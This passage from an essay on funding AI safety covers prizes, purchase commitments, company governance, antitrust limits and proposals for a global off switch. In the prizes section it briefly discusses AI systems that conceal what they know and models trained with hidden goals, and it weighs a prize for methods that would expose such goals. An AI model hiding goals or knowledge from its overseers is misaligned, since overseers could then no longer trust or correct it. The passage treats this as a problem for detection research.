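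Dependence on AI wealth also makes funding unstable. If AI shares doubled, donors could give more just as the technology was advancing quickly, which would be good timing. But researchers could lose their grants if the shares collapsed, even while dangerous models remained in use. Public money is less exposed to AI share prices, though it depends on elections and budgets.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

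With pull funding, a funder pays only for success and doesn't have to guess who will achieve it, but describing success in advance is difficult. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ways to extract information an AI system has, even if its usual answers would conceal it. The centre received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for promising ideas, but nobody solved the problem. To recognise progress, its own researchers had to study each proposal and look for a case in which the proposal would fail, which made the prizes closer to grants than to payment on delivery.

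The Inverse Scaling Prize, which began later in 2022, set a more exact target. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes and no higher prizes. Researchers at Google then tested a still larger model on the 11 winning tasks. All 11 had met the prize's rules, but only four continued to get harder for models as they grew.

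Prizes have worked better for defence against hackers. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA gave $8.5 million to three teams whose AI systems find and repair flaws in software. DARPA could measure success because it had planted flaws in real programs. The competing systems found 54 of the planted flaws, repaired 43 and discovered 18 that nobody had planted. Everyone who uses the software benefits from the repairs, which is why few customers would have paid for such systems on their own.

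A funder could train ten models with hidden goals and offer $100 million for a method that exposes all ten, but an unreliable method could win by luck. If 100 teams enter, each with a method that has a 70% chance of catching any one hidden goal, and all results are independent, the chance that at least one team catches all ten is 94%. With 30 models, the chance that any team catches them all falls to about 0.2%. Even then, a goal that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

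A purchase commitment needs both a product to buy and a way to test it. No government or large donor seems to have made such a commitment for AI safety. In November 2025 the British government promised to spend up to £100 million on AI chips from British companies if the chips met its standards. The government can specify a chip's speed and power consumption, and the companies can sell the same chips to others. A commitment for AI safety would be easiest where the product is as concrete as a chip, such as software that repairs old code or equipment that detects a dangerous virus in the air. It would be hardest for alignment, because buyers don't yet agree on how to tell whether an AI system is aligned.

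### Company structure

Some AI companies have tried to weaken the profit motive through their governance. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company elects a majority of the board. At OpenAI, the non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

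On paper, OpenAI's rule for directors removes the gap between private and social returns, since a director should approve a countermeasure that loses the company money if it prevents enough harm to strangers. In California's lawsuit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, which suggests that the practice may differ. No court has ruled on that claim yet, but the case will test how much a rule for directors affects the decisions of managers and engineers.

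A board sincerely committed to its mission can accept lower profits, but if its company slows down alone, customers, staff and investors may move to a less careful rival. The board might then reasonably conclude that staying ahead serves the mission better. A company's structure can also help fund safety work indirectly. The OpenAI Foundation can sell shares and give the money away as grants, though with the conflict of interest described above.

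### The limits that antitrust law sets

Companies that would lose too much business by slowing down alone might agree to slow down together. Antitrust law makes this risky, because an agreement between competitors to delay or limit their products looks like a cartel, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court said, in effect, that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

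There are good reasons for this caution. In 1969 the US government accused the large car makers of using a joint research agreement to delay equipment that reduced smog. The government said they had promised not to compete in developing it, so no company had to worry that a rival would install cleaner engines first. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Although cooperation on safety can protect the public from a race, it can also protect companies from a rival that takes safety more seriously.

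American antitrust law is more lenient toward companies that do research together than toward companies that agree to hold back. Companies that register a joint research venture face lower damages if they later lose an antitrust suit. AI companies can therefore fund shared safety research with little legal risk, and the accord's regular meetings on safety standards are probably safer than an agreement on when to release models. Trout argues that a compulsory mutual insurer could go further, because it would set safety conditions for all its members with the government's approval. A law that limited every developer equally would avoid the antitrust problem altogether.

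### If defence can't keep up

All these remedies assume that money can buy enough protection, which Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction the default outcome of building superintelligent AI soon. They are pessimistic about investing heavily in defensive technology while AI spreads, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

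If a defence stops 99% of attacks but AI makes attempts a hundred times as common, as many attacks succeed as before there was any defence. Defences also take time to develop. In the Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak, the first trial dose of a vaccine took about six months to arrive, even though scientists already knew the virus. An attacker with several new viruses would leave defenders even less time.

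The argument is weaker for other dangers. Once a software company fixes a flaw, it can send the fix to millions of computers within hours, and the same AI that finds flaws for attackers can find them for defenders first. Some biological defences also work without anyone knowing which virus is coming, including good masks, cleaner indoor air and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Barnett and Scher's objection is a good reason to prefer these general defences to ones against a single known threat.

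More money may help least with loss of control. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, a larger budget may not produce an answer before someone builds one. Barnett and Scher propose that countries instead prepare an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt advanced AI development everywhere, and eventually use it. Similarly, in Gan's model, an end to racing reduced the risk much more than larger safety budgets did.

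A halt would also need technology that the market leaves out. Governments would have to track advanced chips, detect secret training and check one another's data centres without stealing secrets. AI companies have little reason to develop tools that would stop their own work, so governments and charities would have to pay for most of this technology.
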